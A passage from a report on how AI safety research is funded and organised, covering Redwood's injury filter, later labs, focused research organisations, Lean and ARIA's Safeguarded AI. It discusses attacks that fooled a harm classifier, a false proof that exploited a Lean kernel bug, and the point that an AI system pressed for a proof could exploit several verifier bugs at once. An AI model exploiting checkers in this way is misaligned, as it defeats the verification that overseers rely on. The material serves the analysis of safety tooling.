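The project had made so many doubtful choices that it didn't produce a clear negative result either, since someone else might make adversarial training work by doing it better. The team acknowledged this and regretted that its first announcement had overstated the results. Correcting the design would have meant starting almost from scratch, so the researchers moved to simpler tasks that a program could check, but gave those up too after several months. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised them, thought they could have reached that decision in one or two months. They had lost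 a few weeks, for example, to a difficulty that was already well known in the literature.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper on the injury filter, so a computer science department would have recorded the project as a success. Redwood recorded it as a disappointment because it hadn't built the reliable system it set out to build. This supports Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument against rewarding papers when something else matters more. But Redwood's independence also meant that no outside specialist had to approve the plan, and a sceptical reviewer might have caught some of the mistakes before the contractors started work.

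### The critique of 2023

In March 2023, critics writing under a pseudonym published a long assessment of Redwood. They calculated that it had received about $21 million, including $20 million from Open Philanthropy, and counted two papers at major conferences. They found some of the research useful but thought the total output underwhelming for what it cost. In their view, a better-run laboratory could have done as much with $4 million to $8 million over two years.

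They compared Redwood mainly with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which had 24 research staff and about $3 million a year. They put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times as much. That ratio counts the full $21 million Redwood received over two years, but a third of the money was for Constellation, a shared office that Redwood also ran for other organisations. Without the office, the ratio is about 2.3. Pay explains much of the remaining gap. A junior or mid-level engineer at Redwood earned $150,000 to $250,000, while an academic researcher nearby earned $40,000 to $50,000. Redwood was therefore betting that one well-paid engineer would achieve more than about four doctoral students. Counting papers is a poor way to judge engineers hired to build tools, but Redwood published so little of its work that outsiders had few other ways to judge whether the bet had succeeded.

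The critics also thought Redwood's staff were too inexperienced. Its most senior machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, experience they considered roughly equal to a new doctorate. They said it was unsurprising that the injury filter failed, since hundreds or even thousands of researchers had worked on similar defences for almost a decade with little success. On a standard test, the best image classifiers still identified fewer than half of the pictures correctly after an attacker had made barely visible changes to them.

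Steinhardt replied that anyone could tell such a story about any ambitious project that fails. People had advised against many of Steinhardt's own successful projects for similar reasons. Steinhardt thought that Redwood had chosen a good problem and executed it badly, and the critics agreed that the choice of problem was not their main complaint. A funder who rejected every idea with a discouraging history would reject most high-risk research. Still, the critics were surely right that Redwood should have read more, since a few weeks of reading costs far less than a year of engineers' salaries.

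Redwood had also grown too fast. The critics estimated that 25–30% of its spending went on expanding projects before it had a research plan it trusted. About ten people had left, some in layoffs, and some job candidates had spent months on trial, including one who spent four months. A stable team is one of the main reasons to prefer a nonprofit to a university group, and a laboratory that dismisses people each time its plans change loses much of that benefit.

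The last group of complaints concerned Open Philanthropy. One of its two chief executives sat on Redwood's board, another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and many of its staff worked in Redwood's office. The critics worried that people this close to Redwood couldn't judge it impartially.

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, accepted much, but not all, of this criticism. Thomas agreed that the laboratory produced too little and blamed this largely on its structure and weak management. People at Open Philanthropy had themselves suggested faster growth, which Thomas had come to see as a mistake. Thomas also expected most of Redwood's value to come from later years, when it would produce more research per dollar. One reader complained that Thomas's reply barely addressed inexperience or the ties to the funder.

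Others pointed to benefits that the critics had undervalued, including the recruitment of staff for other groups, which a comparison based on papers leaves out. A researcher at ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models, said that Redwood's training courses and other outreach had been ARC Evals' biggest single source of staff. The researcher was a friend of people at Redwood, but gave specific numbers, citing three employees and two people on trial periods.

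### Hindsight and survival

Redwood later changed its research agenda and grew, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* now praises its record of pioneering important lines of work. The failed filter therefore looks like a useful early lesson. If the money had stopped in 2023, people would probably remember it as a waste of several million dollars, or not at all. Redwood's survival involved some luck. The charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had promised it $6.6 million but collapsed before paying, and a laboratory that depended on that one grant might have closed.

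Case histories of surviving laboratories can mislead because of survivorship bias. Suppose 20 new laboratories each have a 25% chance of a good first result, purely by luck, and donors renew only the lucky ones. On average, five survive. Someone who studies only those five will notice that they all paid well and had experienced founders, and may conclude that these things made them succeed. But the 15 that closed may have had the same pay and similar founders.

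The critics of 2023 had a similar problem. They compared Redwood's best paper with two excellent papers by independent researchers and doctoral students, and said they had picked the best examples. Those two papers cost little, but a funder can't support only the doctoral students who turn out to be excellent, so a fair estimate of the cost would include funding for the others whose projects came to nothing.

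Case histories can show how one decision led to another. Redwood's instructions to its contractors, for example, led to many borderline attacks. Redwood also showed that a new nonprofit could organise hundreds of thousands of human judgements, which is hard for a professor with three students. But case histories can't establish how often new laboratories will succeed. The evidence is even thinner for the newer and larger nonprofits, because most public information about them comes from their own announcements and they have short track records.

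### FAR.AI and LawZero

FAR.AI, a nonprofit whose founder Adam Gleave doubted that universities could support expensive engineers, has grown more gradually. It started in 2022 and had about 15 researchers when it announced more than $30 million in commitments (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). The funders were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a policy centre, and a safety fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. FAR.AI planned to double its research staff to more than 30 within a year.

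A researcher paid $200,000 a year costs $325,000 with the overheads assumed earlier, so $30 million would pay for about 92 researcher-years, or a team of 30 for three years. In practice it will pay for fewer, because FAR.AI also runs conferences and a shared office in Berkeley, and it planned to add a policy research team and fellowships for more than 20 people a year. Its range of funders gives it some protection if one loses interest. Its stated aim of three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028 would be hard to use as a milestone, because nobody has defined what counts as a major breakthrough.

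LawZero is closer to a single engineering project. Yoshua Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and does not pursue goals of its own. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) describes one intended use, which is to estimate the probability that an AI agent's action will cause harm and block the action if the probability is above some limit. Redwood's filter did the same with sentences in stories. LawZero will therefore have the same difficulty proving that its system almost never misses, and its contractors can't recognise every harmful action by reading a sentence.

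Waters (2025), in *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, reports that LawZero began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. Its donors included Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. That is about $20 million a year, or $1.3 million for each of the original researchers, so the plan presumably allowed for a lot of hiring or computing.

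LawZero's initial funding was meant to last eighteen months from its launch, until December 2026. A grant from the Gates Foundation has since brought the total to more than $35 million, according to LawZero, but another $5 million lasts only three months at the planned rate of spending. Its grant from the Alignment Project adds at most £1 million. A famous founder can raise such sums again more easily than most people, but LawZero has still had to look for more money well before anyone could say whether the new kind of AI system it is trying to build works. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the research had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution. This is encouraging, but he also has to raise the laboratory's money, which gives him a reason to sound optimistic.

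### Resolution

The people who ran the Alignment Project at the AI Security Institute (AISI) have left to start a laboratory, Resolution, with researchers from Timaeus. Timaeus is a nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how AI models learn. Resolution began in June 2026 under the name Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist, leads it. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, had earlier given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

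Resolution works on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Companies mostly test their models and fix the problems they find. Testing shows how a model behaves in the situations tried, but Resolution wants reasons to expect good behaviour in situations that nobody can test safely. One such reason would be a proof that, under certain assumptions, the chance of a training method producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training time and data increase. The founders don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but they hope to prove it for simplified cases and then run experiments to bring actual training closer to the assumptions.

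The founders' case for a large organisation depends on AI agents, since much of the work otherwise looks suited to a few mathematicians with laptops, whom universities can support quite well. They want agents to do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments, while people decide which questions to pursue. That requires a lot of computing and ordinary engineering, such as software that has one company's model check another's work. The founders think combining proofs and experiments will make it safer to rely on agents, because each can expose errors that the other misses. They also admit that agents will make some mistakes that are very hard to catch, and that the approach may not work in time.

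They give several other reasons for size:

- Researchers in different areas can help each other more quickly in one building. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get about six exchanges.
- AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with an outside group that has weak security. A large organisation can spread the cost of good security over many projects.
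- Donors may find it easier to give a very large sum to one organisation than to many small ones.

Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company, which would have solved the problems of security and access to models. They decided against it partly because they "might need to yell" if they find that alignment is harder than people hope. They also think that company safety teams have settled on too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. To keep some of the advantages of small groups, Resolution gives each research director a lot of freedom over hiring and research direction.

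The founders say that no single approach they know of is very likely to succeed, so they will try many in parallel. But the approaches all rely on the same automation, so they may all fail together. The founders reasonably argue that partial successes in different areas might complement each other. For example, one theory might identify the moments in training that matter most, and another might specify what to teach the model at those moments. In that case, several approaches could be worth more in one organisation than in separate ones.

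Resolution published *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* in July 2026. Coefficient calls the grant its largest ever for AI safety. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts it at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when OpenAI launched as a nonprofit. Coefficient confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project, which had roughly a quarter as much to give away, planned to choose its recipients about four months after launch.

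The base grant is $108 million of the total. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Unlike X-Labs teams, Resolution doesn't have to deliver technical results to get the rest of the money, so it can spend two years on ideas that fail and still qualify. This is roughly how exploration should be funded under Manso's theory. But these conditions reward growth, and Redwood's early trouble came partly from growing before it knew what to do. Resolution's first grant is also 16 times the size of Redwood's, although the critics of 2023 wanted funders to give young organisations small grants until they had a record.

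The strongest defence of the grant is that the founders are much more experienced than Redwood's were. Irving worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind before joining AISI, and helped to develop the method that companies now use to train chatbots on human preferences. The main complaint of Redwood's critics was that it lacked people with this kind of experience. Nobody yet knows whether such experience is enough to prevent the problems of rapid growth, since managing 80 people is a different skill from doing research.

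The money may also run out sooner than it seems. Resolution promises pay well above nonprofit and academic levels, though its staff won't get shares as they might at AI companies. At an average salary of $300,000 and with the same assumptions about overheads, 40 people would cost $19.5 million a year and 80 would cost $39 million. The base grant would then last between 2.8 and 5.5 years, not counting any spending on computing. If the early work succeeds, the founders expect to need much more, perhaps ten times their first target of $100 million to $150 million.

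Some of Resolution's output will come at the expense of other organisations' work. Its founders say experienced researchers are scarce and they may be competing with other safety organisations for them. They don't plan to train people who still need close supervision. If a good researcher leaves a university for Resolution, the field gains only the difference between what they do there and what they would have done at the university, and it may lose the students they would have taught. A future case history of Resolution will probably cover its discoveries but leave out these losses.

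### Project Tailwind

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for what it calls philanthropic founders, people who would build something useful that no market will pay for. Coefficient Giving pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. It thinks many of the best candidates work at the leading AI companies.

The money comes in stages with names borrowed from venture capital, as Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains:

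| Stage | Amount | Purpose | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop the idea, test it and find a team | 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand the organisation | 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Expand a proven organisation, or start one with an exceptional team | not fixed |

A founder doesn't need a registered organisation to get first-stage funding. Later stages have no fixed application dates, so a team that has tested its idea and made progress after three months can apply for the next stage at once. Coefficient doesn't agree technical milestones with teams in advance, so its staff decide each time whether they still believe in the team. Strong applicants may go straight to a short meeting and get a quick decision afterwards. For-profit companies can apply if they are public-benefit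 corporations, a legal form that commits them to a social purpose, but Coefficient says it is better placed to fund nonprofits.

A seed grant would suit the three-year checker. Six engineers on $300,000 each would cost $8.8 million over three years, leaving more than $11 million for computing if the grant is at the top of the range. The team could pay several times a university salary and wouldn't need to publish anything along the way.

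Funding teams in stages saves money when the first stage helps identify which ones will succeed. Suppose 20 teams apply and two of them would succeed, but nobody knows which. Giving all 20 the full $20 million costs $400 million, or $200 million per success. Now suppose each team first gets $1 million for a trial, which 90% of the good teams and 30% of the others pass. About seven teams then receive the full $20 million, the total cost falls to $164 million, and the funder can expect 1.8 successes at about $91 million each.

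But a team building the checker may have nothing to show after a year even if it will succeed in the third. If good teams pass the trial at the same 30% rate as the rest, the funder spends $140 million and can expect only 0.6 successes. Each success then costs about $233 million, which is worse than having no trial. The NIH's small exploratory grants have the same weakness. Staging will therefore work best for projects whose main uncertainty a team can settle early, for instance by trying the checker's method on a small model. For other projects, Coefficient would have to renew grants with few results to judge by, relying on its trust in the founders' judgement.

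Coefficient has organised itself to make grant decisions quickly. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after the first conversation. The grant was to start an institute that draws mathematicians into AI safety. ARPA-E's programme directors have similar freedom, but they see outside reviews first. A founder with an unusual idea will probably find Coefficient's process much easier, but it gives specialists fewer chances to point out that the idea has already been tried and failed.

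## Temporary organisations built around one technical goal

A focused research organisation (FRO) builds one tool, dataset or platform, and then closes or becomes something else. Resolution's founders, by contrast, plan a large laboratory that will try many approaches at once. An FRO would suit the three-year checker quite well. The engineers could work on it full-time without writing papers, and donors wouldn't have to support a permanent laboratory. But somebody would still have to maintain the checker after the FRO ended.

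*Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) proposed temporary organisations for mid-sized projects that universities, venture capitalists and government laboratories do not take on. The article's summary describes organisations with $20 million to $100 million to spend over about five years. Each would pursue milestones its founders had set in advance, such as improving the resolution of a measuring system tenfold or gathering a certain amount of data.

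### From a missing tool to a new owner

Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick had founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that starts FROs, the year before. By late 2025 it had launched almost a dozen, mostly in the life sciences. Their *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* explains how they start FROs.

Convergent begins by looking for gaps in a field, where scientists can't do something because nobody has built the tool. Busy researchers rarely work out ideas for such tools in detail unless they have a real chance of funding, so Convergent hires fellows, supports workshops and questions scientists. It then discards any project that a university group, company or government laboratory could do. Marblestone and Gamick think there are perhaps 100 to 200 suitable gaps across science. Filling them all at $20 million to $50 million each would cost between $2 billion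 and $10 billion.

A focused research organisation (FRO) has 10 to 30 full-time staff and $20 million to $50 million to spend over three to seven years. An FRO in the middle of these ranges, with 20 people and $35 million for five years, can spend $350,000 per person per year, including equipment. The team works through a series of technical goals. One FRO, E11 Bio, aims to make mapping the wiring of a brain a hundred times cheaper.

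The founders also plan from the start who will take over the result. A permanent foundation could maintain it, a government could support it as a public good, or a company could sell it. The Federation of American Scientists recommended in its blueprint that each FRO have a clear end point and that departing employees get help with their next move. Good engineers may want a promise of that help before they leave a permanent job.

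### What Convergent learned

Marblestone and Gamick run the organisation they are assessing, and they need donors for more FROs. They don't name any FRO that failed or compare any FRO with a similar project elsewhere. Their account is most convincing where they admit that something went badly.

Many early proposals for focused research organisations (FROs) modelled their milestones on DARPA's contracts, which set specific numerical goals years ahead. This worked badly because the teams couldn't forecast the right goals and learned most from their own failures. Suppose a team sets a goal for every quarter of a three-year project, and each goal independently has a 90% chance of still making sense when its date arrives. The chance that all twelve do is 0.9^12, or 28%.

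Convergent now tells teams to keep one long-term aim and revise their near-term goals several times a year. It still recommends go/no-go points, where the team asks whether the project's premise holds. Revising goals fits Manso's model of exploration, but it makes progress harder for donors to judge, since a failing team can also revise its goals. Convergent tries to prevent this by sitting on each FRO's board and holding the team to its most important milestones. But it also launched the FRO and helped raise its money, so it isn't very impartial.

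FROs have recruited people who had chaired university departments and helped to found major company laboratories. This was easier than Marblestone and Gamick had expected, as they had worried that scientists would refuse to give up academic freedom, tenure or company shares for a temporary job in an untested kind of organisation. But FROs struggle to match large technology companies' salaries for some highly paid posts, and an AI safety FRO would have many of these. Convergent's success in hiring biologists is therefore weak evidence that the checker's team would be easy to assemble.

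Some founders found it hard to make big decisions quickly, release work before it felt perfect, and lead a team that kept growing and changing. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience, which might have helped Redwood Research in its first two years.

Raising more money halfway through was also hard, because looking for donors left less time to build. Convergent therefore tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start, preferably from several donors. It would also like to start some projects with just enough money to find out whether a full FRO is practical. Both ideas are sensible, but they conflict. Giving a team five years of money at the start protects it from the distraction of fundraising, but the donor loses more if the idea is bad than they would on a short trial.

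Marblestone and Gamick also learned that a working prototype speeds up research only if people use it, so each FRO now recruits a committee of experts to help with adoption. Outside partners can also save time. Forest Neurotech, which is developing brain-computer interfaces, saved months of work by getting early access to another firm's ultrasound chips. For the checker, the equivalent would be access to an AI company's unreleased models, although the company could end that access if it disliked the results.

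### The Lean FRO

The FRO closest to AI reliability maintains Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program of about 8,000 lines, called the kernel, checks every step. Programmers can also use Lean to prove that software meets its specification. This is useful when an AI system has written the proof or the software, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever the author is. As long as the kernel is correct, mistakes elsewhere in Lean cannot let a false proof through.

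Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in August 2023, with five years to make Lean self-sustaining. *Report from the FRO* (Breitner, 2025) lists its funders as the Simons and Sloan foundations, the Richard Merkin Foundation, Convergent, and Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets. In July 2025, Gerko gave $10 million, half to the FRO and half to a new organisation for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The FRO's half pays for five engineers for three years, or about $333,000 per engineer per year.

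*The State of Lean* (De Moura, 2026) reports more than 90,000 installations of Lean's add-on for a popular code editor since the start of 2024, and more than 50 university courses that use Lean. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI use it, and at least five AI start-ups have built on it. Installations overstate use, since some people install software and never open it. The boom in AI mathematics would also have brought Lean new users under almost any management.

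Still, the FRO has done a lot of work that a professor would struggle to justify to a tenure committee. It halved the memory needed to open Mathlib, rewrote confusing error messages, and replaced Lean's old compiler, the program that turns Lean code into something a computer can run. Work on the new compiler began in late 2022, then stopped until 2025. Outsiders also helped. In one release, the computing work needed to check Mathlib fell by 9.7%, mostly because of contributions from one outsider, Jovan Gerbscheid.

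The Lean FRO is better evidence about building and maintaining software than about taking on technical risk. A 2015 paper introduced Lean, so the FRO's founders started with a working system and keen users. The checker's team would have neither, and its method might prove impossible.

The Lean FRO has also begun planning over shorter periods as its term has gone on. Its first-year roadmap included measurable aims, such as reducing the time needed to check a million lines of code. In September 2026 it switched from yearly to six-month roadmaps because its field was changing too quickly for a year-long plan. It also decided not to build a debugger, a tool for finding mistakes in programs, although users kept asking for one. AI agents had become good at finding mistakes, and the FRO didn't want to assign scarce engineers to a tool that mattered less every month. Under a DARPA-style contract,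 the team might have had to build the debugger anyway.

The Lean FRO now runs three AI projects of its own. In one, Hex, people write specifications for algebra software, and AI agents write the code and prove that it meets the specifications. The FRO reports that the results already compete with the best unverified software. Hex is a small example of how people might rely on AI-written code without reading all of it, though they still have to get the specifications right.

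### A false disproof

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was false because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The FRO pushed a fix within an hour, according to its *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

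The bug is serious because it lets someone prove a contradiction, and anyone who can do that can prove anything. It got past even Comparator, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted people or machines. Independent kernels offer some protection. One of them, nanoda, didn't have this bug but had a different one, and Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* notes that Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both.

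De Moura had argued in January that if several independent kernels accept a proof, a bug is very unlikely to affect them all. This argument works well for accidental mistakes. If a mistake has a one in 1,000 chance of slipping past each of three kernels, and the kernels fail independently, it has a one in a billion chance of slipping past all three. But an attacker can search for one weakness in each kernel and put all three into the same proof. An AI system under strong pressure to produce a proof could do the same, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

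The FRO has responded by making it easier for ordinary users to run several kernels, testing its own more heavily, and working with AI teams that have access to unreleased models. This is a good argument for paying staff to maintain a checking tool, since a doctoral student who wrote the kernel and graduated in 2025 might not have fixed it within an hour. The response also shows how badly a safety checker would need maintenance, because some of its users would be looking for ways around it.

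### After August 2028

De Moura says the FRO must support itself by August 2028, when it is due to become the Lean Foundation. The FRO had about 20 members in 2026. If they all cost as much as the engineers on Gerko's grant, the foundation will need roughly $6.7 million a year.

Companies that depend on Lean could fund it, but each has an incentive to let the others pay. Harmonic, an AI company that calls Lean the backbone of its mission, announced its first donation in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. On the same estimate, $300,000 covers about 16 days, so the foundation would need 22 such donations every year. De Moura also works for Amazon, which uses Lean. A foundation that depends on a few large users may have to put their requests first. That seems a modest danger for a proof assistant, because anyone can run the kernel and check its answers,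 but it would be a bigger problem for a tool that rates AI companies' models.

Some people would start a company instead of relying on donations. In *For-Profit Micro Focused Research Organizations*, Wagen (2023) jokingly presents the start-up as a new kind of institution, which would raise about $10 million from investors, hire experienced scientists instead of trainees, and stay useful by having to make a profit. Wagen argues that much academic research is applied enough that someone would pay for the results, and that a company has to give its customers something they value. Wagen suspects that profit is the least bad incentive for applied research.

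Lean provides some evidence for each side. Harmonic and the other start-ups do mathematical research for profit, as Wagen would expect. But they rely on a language that charitable donors paid for and anyone can use for free. A company that owned Lean could have charged them, but it might then have lost many of the teachers and volunteers who made Lean worth using. Wagen accepts that some research is a public good and wants start-ups to exist alongside FROs rather than replace them. Either a start-up or an FRO might suit the checker. AI companies might pay for a private tool that finds faults in their models, but they have less reason to pay for one that lets everybody else find those faults.

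### The safety proposals

Britain's ARIA and Convergent invited proposals for FROs in areas that ARIA wanted to develop, including mathematics for safe AI. They received nearly 100 applications, and five teams joined a six-month residency to develop their ideas. One team was working on hardware-enabled governance of AI, which means building features into chips or computers that help outsiders check or limit how people use them. ARIA also runs its own safety programme.

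In April 2026 Convergent launched two FROs from the residency. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) describes them as Echo Labs, which will monitor and forecast the condition of ecosystems, and Meridial, which is building a microscope to track connections in living brains. ARIA gave them £7 million and £14 million respectively. Neither is an AI safety project, so the hardware team was not one of the two. This is only weak evidence against safety FROs in general, because if two of the five teams had been chosen at random, any given team would have had a 60% chance of missing out.

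In the United States, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, has promoted similar organisations. It proposed the Great Refactor, an effort to use AI to rewrite widely used software in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common security bugs. This aim suits an FRO because engineers can test whether the new program behaves like the old one. Lean could help, since a tool called Aeneas verifies Rust programs by translating them into Lean.

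The institute's co-founder Caleb Watney also proposed 25 "X-Labs" in August 2025. Each would get $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years to research the use of AI in science. Some awards would fund projects much like FROs, and others would fund organisations that start FROs, like Convergent. The full plan would cost $1.75 billion to $8.75 billion. NSF then announced a programme that matched much of Watney's proposal, with similar annual budgets, and later named it X-Labs.

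### NSF X-Labs

In May 2026, NSF committed $1.5 billion to X-Labs over a decade. That averages $150 million a year, enough for three teams at the maximum of $50 million a year each, or 15 teams at $10 million. When NSF first described the plan in December 2025, its staff expected to choose one or two teams per topic for the main phase, according to AIP's *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams*. For the five topics NSF has announced, that would mean five to ten teams with an average of $15 million to $30 million a year each.

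NSF pays the teams through "other transaction" contracts, which fall outside the normal rules for grants and government purchasing, so NSF and each team can negotiate terms to suit the project. This flexibility has also left applicants unsure what the terms will be. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reported that NSF had not written the criteria for entering the main phase when the first proposals were nearly due, and that one official couldn't say how much of the budget a team could spend on building a laboratory. NSF promises in its solicitation to give teams the criteria by the start of the trial phase.

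NSF's *Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging*, the announcement for one of the first topics, schedules a nine-month trial phase from November 2026, a go/no-go review from June 2027, and a main phase for successful teams from August. Teams would therefore have only seven months before the review begins. In that time, each team has to write plans for its governance, data, security, intellectual property and future milestones, along with three budgets of different sizes. It can add technical milestones but won't have long to meet them, so the review will probably test whether a team can organise itself more than whether its technology works.

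| Topic | What NSF wants | Call for proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging | New ways to measure and see things | May 2026 |
| Quantum Systems: Interconnects and Integrated Photonics | Parts that carry quantum information between systems | May 2026 |
| Super Intelligence for Physical Systems | AI for robots, sensors and other machines | September 2026 |
| From Sequence to Function | Proteins and genomes that behave as their designers intended | October 2026 |
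| Computation at the Limit of Physics | Computers that use far less energy | November 2026 |

None of these topics is about AI safety. The closest is physical systems, which NSF at first called AI for Physical Systems. CU Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, a guide for the university's own applicants, lists suitable projects such as robot swarms and training data to prepare machines for varied real-world conditions, including contact with people. A team trying to make robots reliable around people might fit, but one that wanted to check language models probably wouldn't.

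NSF's general rules create two more difficulties for safety projects. The solicitation excludes technologies that already attract substantial investment from industry or venture capital. AI does, so the checker's team would have to persuade NSF that verification is a separate and neglected technology. NSF also wants teams to produce commercially viable platforms that private investors will then pay to expand, which suits a tool with paying customers better than one its makers want to give away.

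A safety topic could still appear, because NSF asked the public in September to suggest more topics. The programme has no results yet. NSF had hoped to select its first teams in the first half of 2026, but its programme page still named no winners on 3 December.

Watney told AIP that X-Labs would be a true experiment only if it had some way to fail, and hoped NSF would compare its results with those of traditional grants. That comparison will be difficult with five to ten teams, because even with ten, one team's result will change the success rate by ten percentage points.

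### When nobody can write down the goal

The main objection to focused research organisations (FROs) for AI safety is that they need a goal that can be specified in advance, and much alignment research doesn't have one. An engineer can specify a microscope with ten times the resolution without knowing how to build it. Nobody can yet write a similar specification for an AI system that reliably does what people intend, and working out that specification is a large part of the research.

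Convergent's experience partly answers this objection. Its teams don't need to know in advance how they will reach their aim, and they change their near-term goals all the time. But the aim itself is fixed, which is often not the case in alignment. The Lean FRO could drop its debugger and shorten its plans because its team always knew that Lean should check proofs quickly and reject false ones.

A poorly chosen numerical milestone can be worse than none. Suppose a focused research organisation (FRO) had built Redwood's injury filter, with a milestone of missing fewer than one injury in 1,000. The first classifier already missed only about one in 1,200 in ordinary text, so the funder would have paid before the team had added any attacks to the training data. The team would have met its milestone without achieving its aim, because people could still fool every later version of the filter.

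The checker is in a better position because its founders could promise to test one precisely defined property on any model of up to 100 billion parameters, within a day, on 64 chips. Outsiders could time the test, and a proof in Lean could show that the checking method never approves a model that lacks the property. Neither the timing nor the proof would show that the property makes a model safe. Somebody has to settle that first, and one or two researchers with a small grant could probably do it more cheaply than 20 engineers.

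The same is true of large sets of human judgements, secure software for experiments on dangerous models, and tools for looking inside a model. People can describe these well enough to build them, and many research groups could use them. But Resolution's founders don't yet know which of their theories will work, so it would be a mistake to make them commit to one tool for the next five years. Marblestone and Gamick would probably agree, since they think most scientific projects don't need an FRO.

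Model designs change so quickly that even a well-specified safety tool could be obsolete before the team finishes it. At each go/no-go point, the funder of a safety FRO should therefore ask the team whether the tool works and ask its intended users whether they still want it.

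## A government agency led by programme directors: the ARIA case

In 2025 ARIA, Britain's version of DARPA, invited applications for a single £18 million grant to found a nonprofit AI laboratory. It cancelled the competition before choosing a winner because it had come to expect that AI companies would soon build most of what it wanted from the laboratory. This ability to change course quickly is useful in a field that moves as fast as AI, but hard on applicants.

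An Act of Parliament created ARIA, and the government's science department sponsors it. Each programme director publishes a document, called a thesis, that explains what the programme should make possible and why it is worth trying. ARIA looks for goals that nobody is likely to reach without its help. The director divides the goal into parts, invites proposals for each, and agrees milestones with the winners, who report on progress and costs every quarter. The director can also redirect the work, as at ARPA-E.

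One of these programmes, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million, about twice as much as the Alignment Project. It began in 2024 and ends in December 2027. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who has spent years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI systems are trustworthy.

### Proofs that a small program can check

The original plan was to let people use very capable AI without having to trust it. ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a "gatekeeper" that would stand between a powerful AI system and the real world.

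Suppose an electricity company wants AI to run part of its grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety specification, such as keeping the chance of a blackout below one in 10,000. A powerful AI system, locked in a secure facility, then designs a controller and a proof that it meets the specification. A small, separate program checks the proof, and the company uses the controller only if the proof passes. A simpler backup controller takes over if something unexpected happens.

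This works only if proofs are much easier to check than to find. One type of proof gives every possible state *x* of the grid a danger score *V*(*x*). The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 in any state that counts as a blackout. Suppose the controller never lets the score rise on average:

E[*V*(next state) | current state *x*] ≤ *V*(*x*) for every *x*.

The chance of ever reaching a blackout is then at most the starting score. If that score is 0.0001, the chance is at most one in 10,000, however long the grid runs. The AI system can use any method to search for a suitable *V*, including training a neural network. The checker only has to confirm the three conditions, though that can be difficult when the grid has a vast number of possible states.

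The guarantee covers only the model of the grid. If the engineers forgot that a heatwave can disable several power lines at once, there could still be a blackout even though the proof is valid. Much of the programme's work therefore involves helping people write good models and specifications and notice what they have left out.

ARIA gave different kinds of work to different kinds of institution. The theory teams had to define the mathematical languages for these models and proofs, in a document about as long as a dissertation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 projects for these teams, 16 of them led by universities. For the software, ARIA looked for three to six teams of developers to share £14.2 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Nine more teams explored possible uses, two of them led by Oxford researchers (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded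 ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). This division fits the theory of academic incentives quite well.

### The helicopter that resisted hackers

ARIA's main precedent is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme in which DARPA paid teams to build vehicles whose software hackers couldn't break into. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the fullest account. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led HACMS, so she is partly judging her own work. The most important results, however, came from a separate group of professional hackers, the Red Team.

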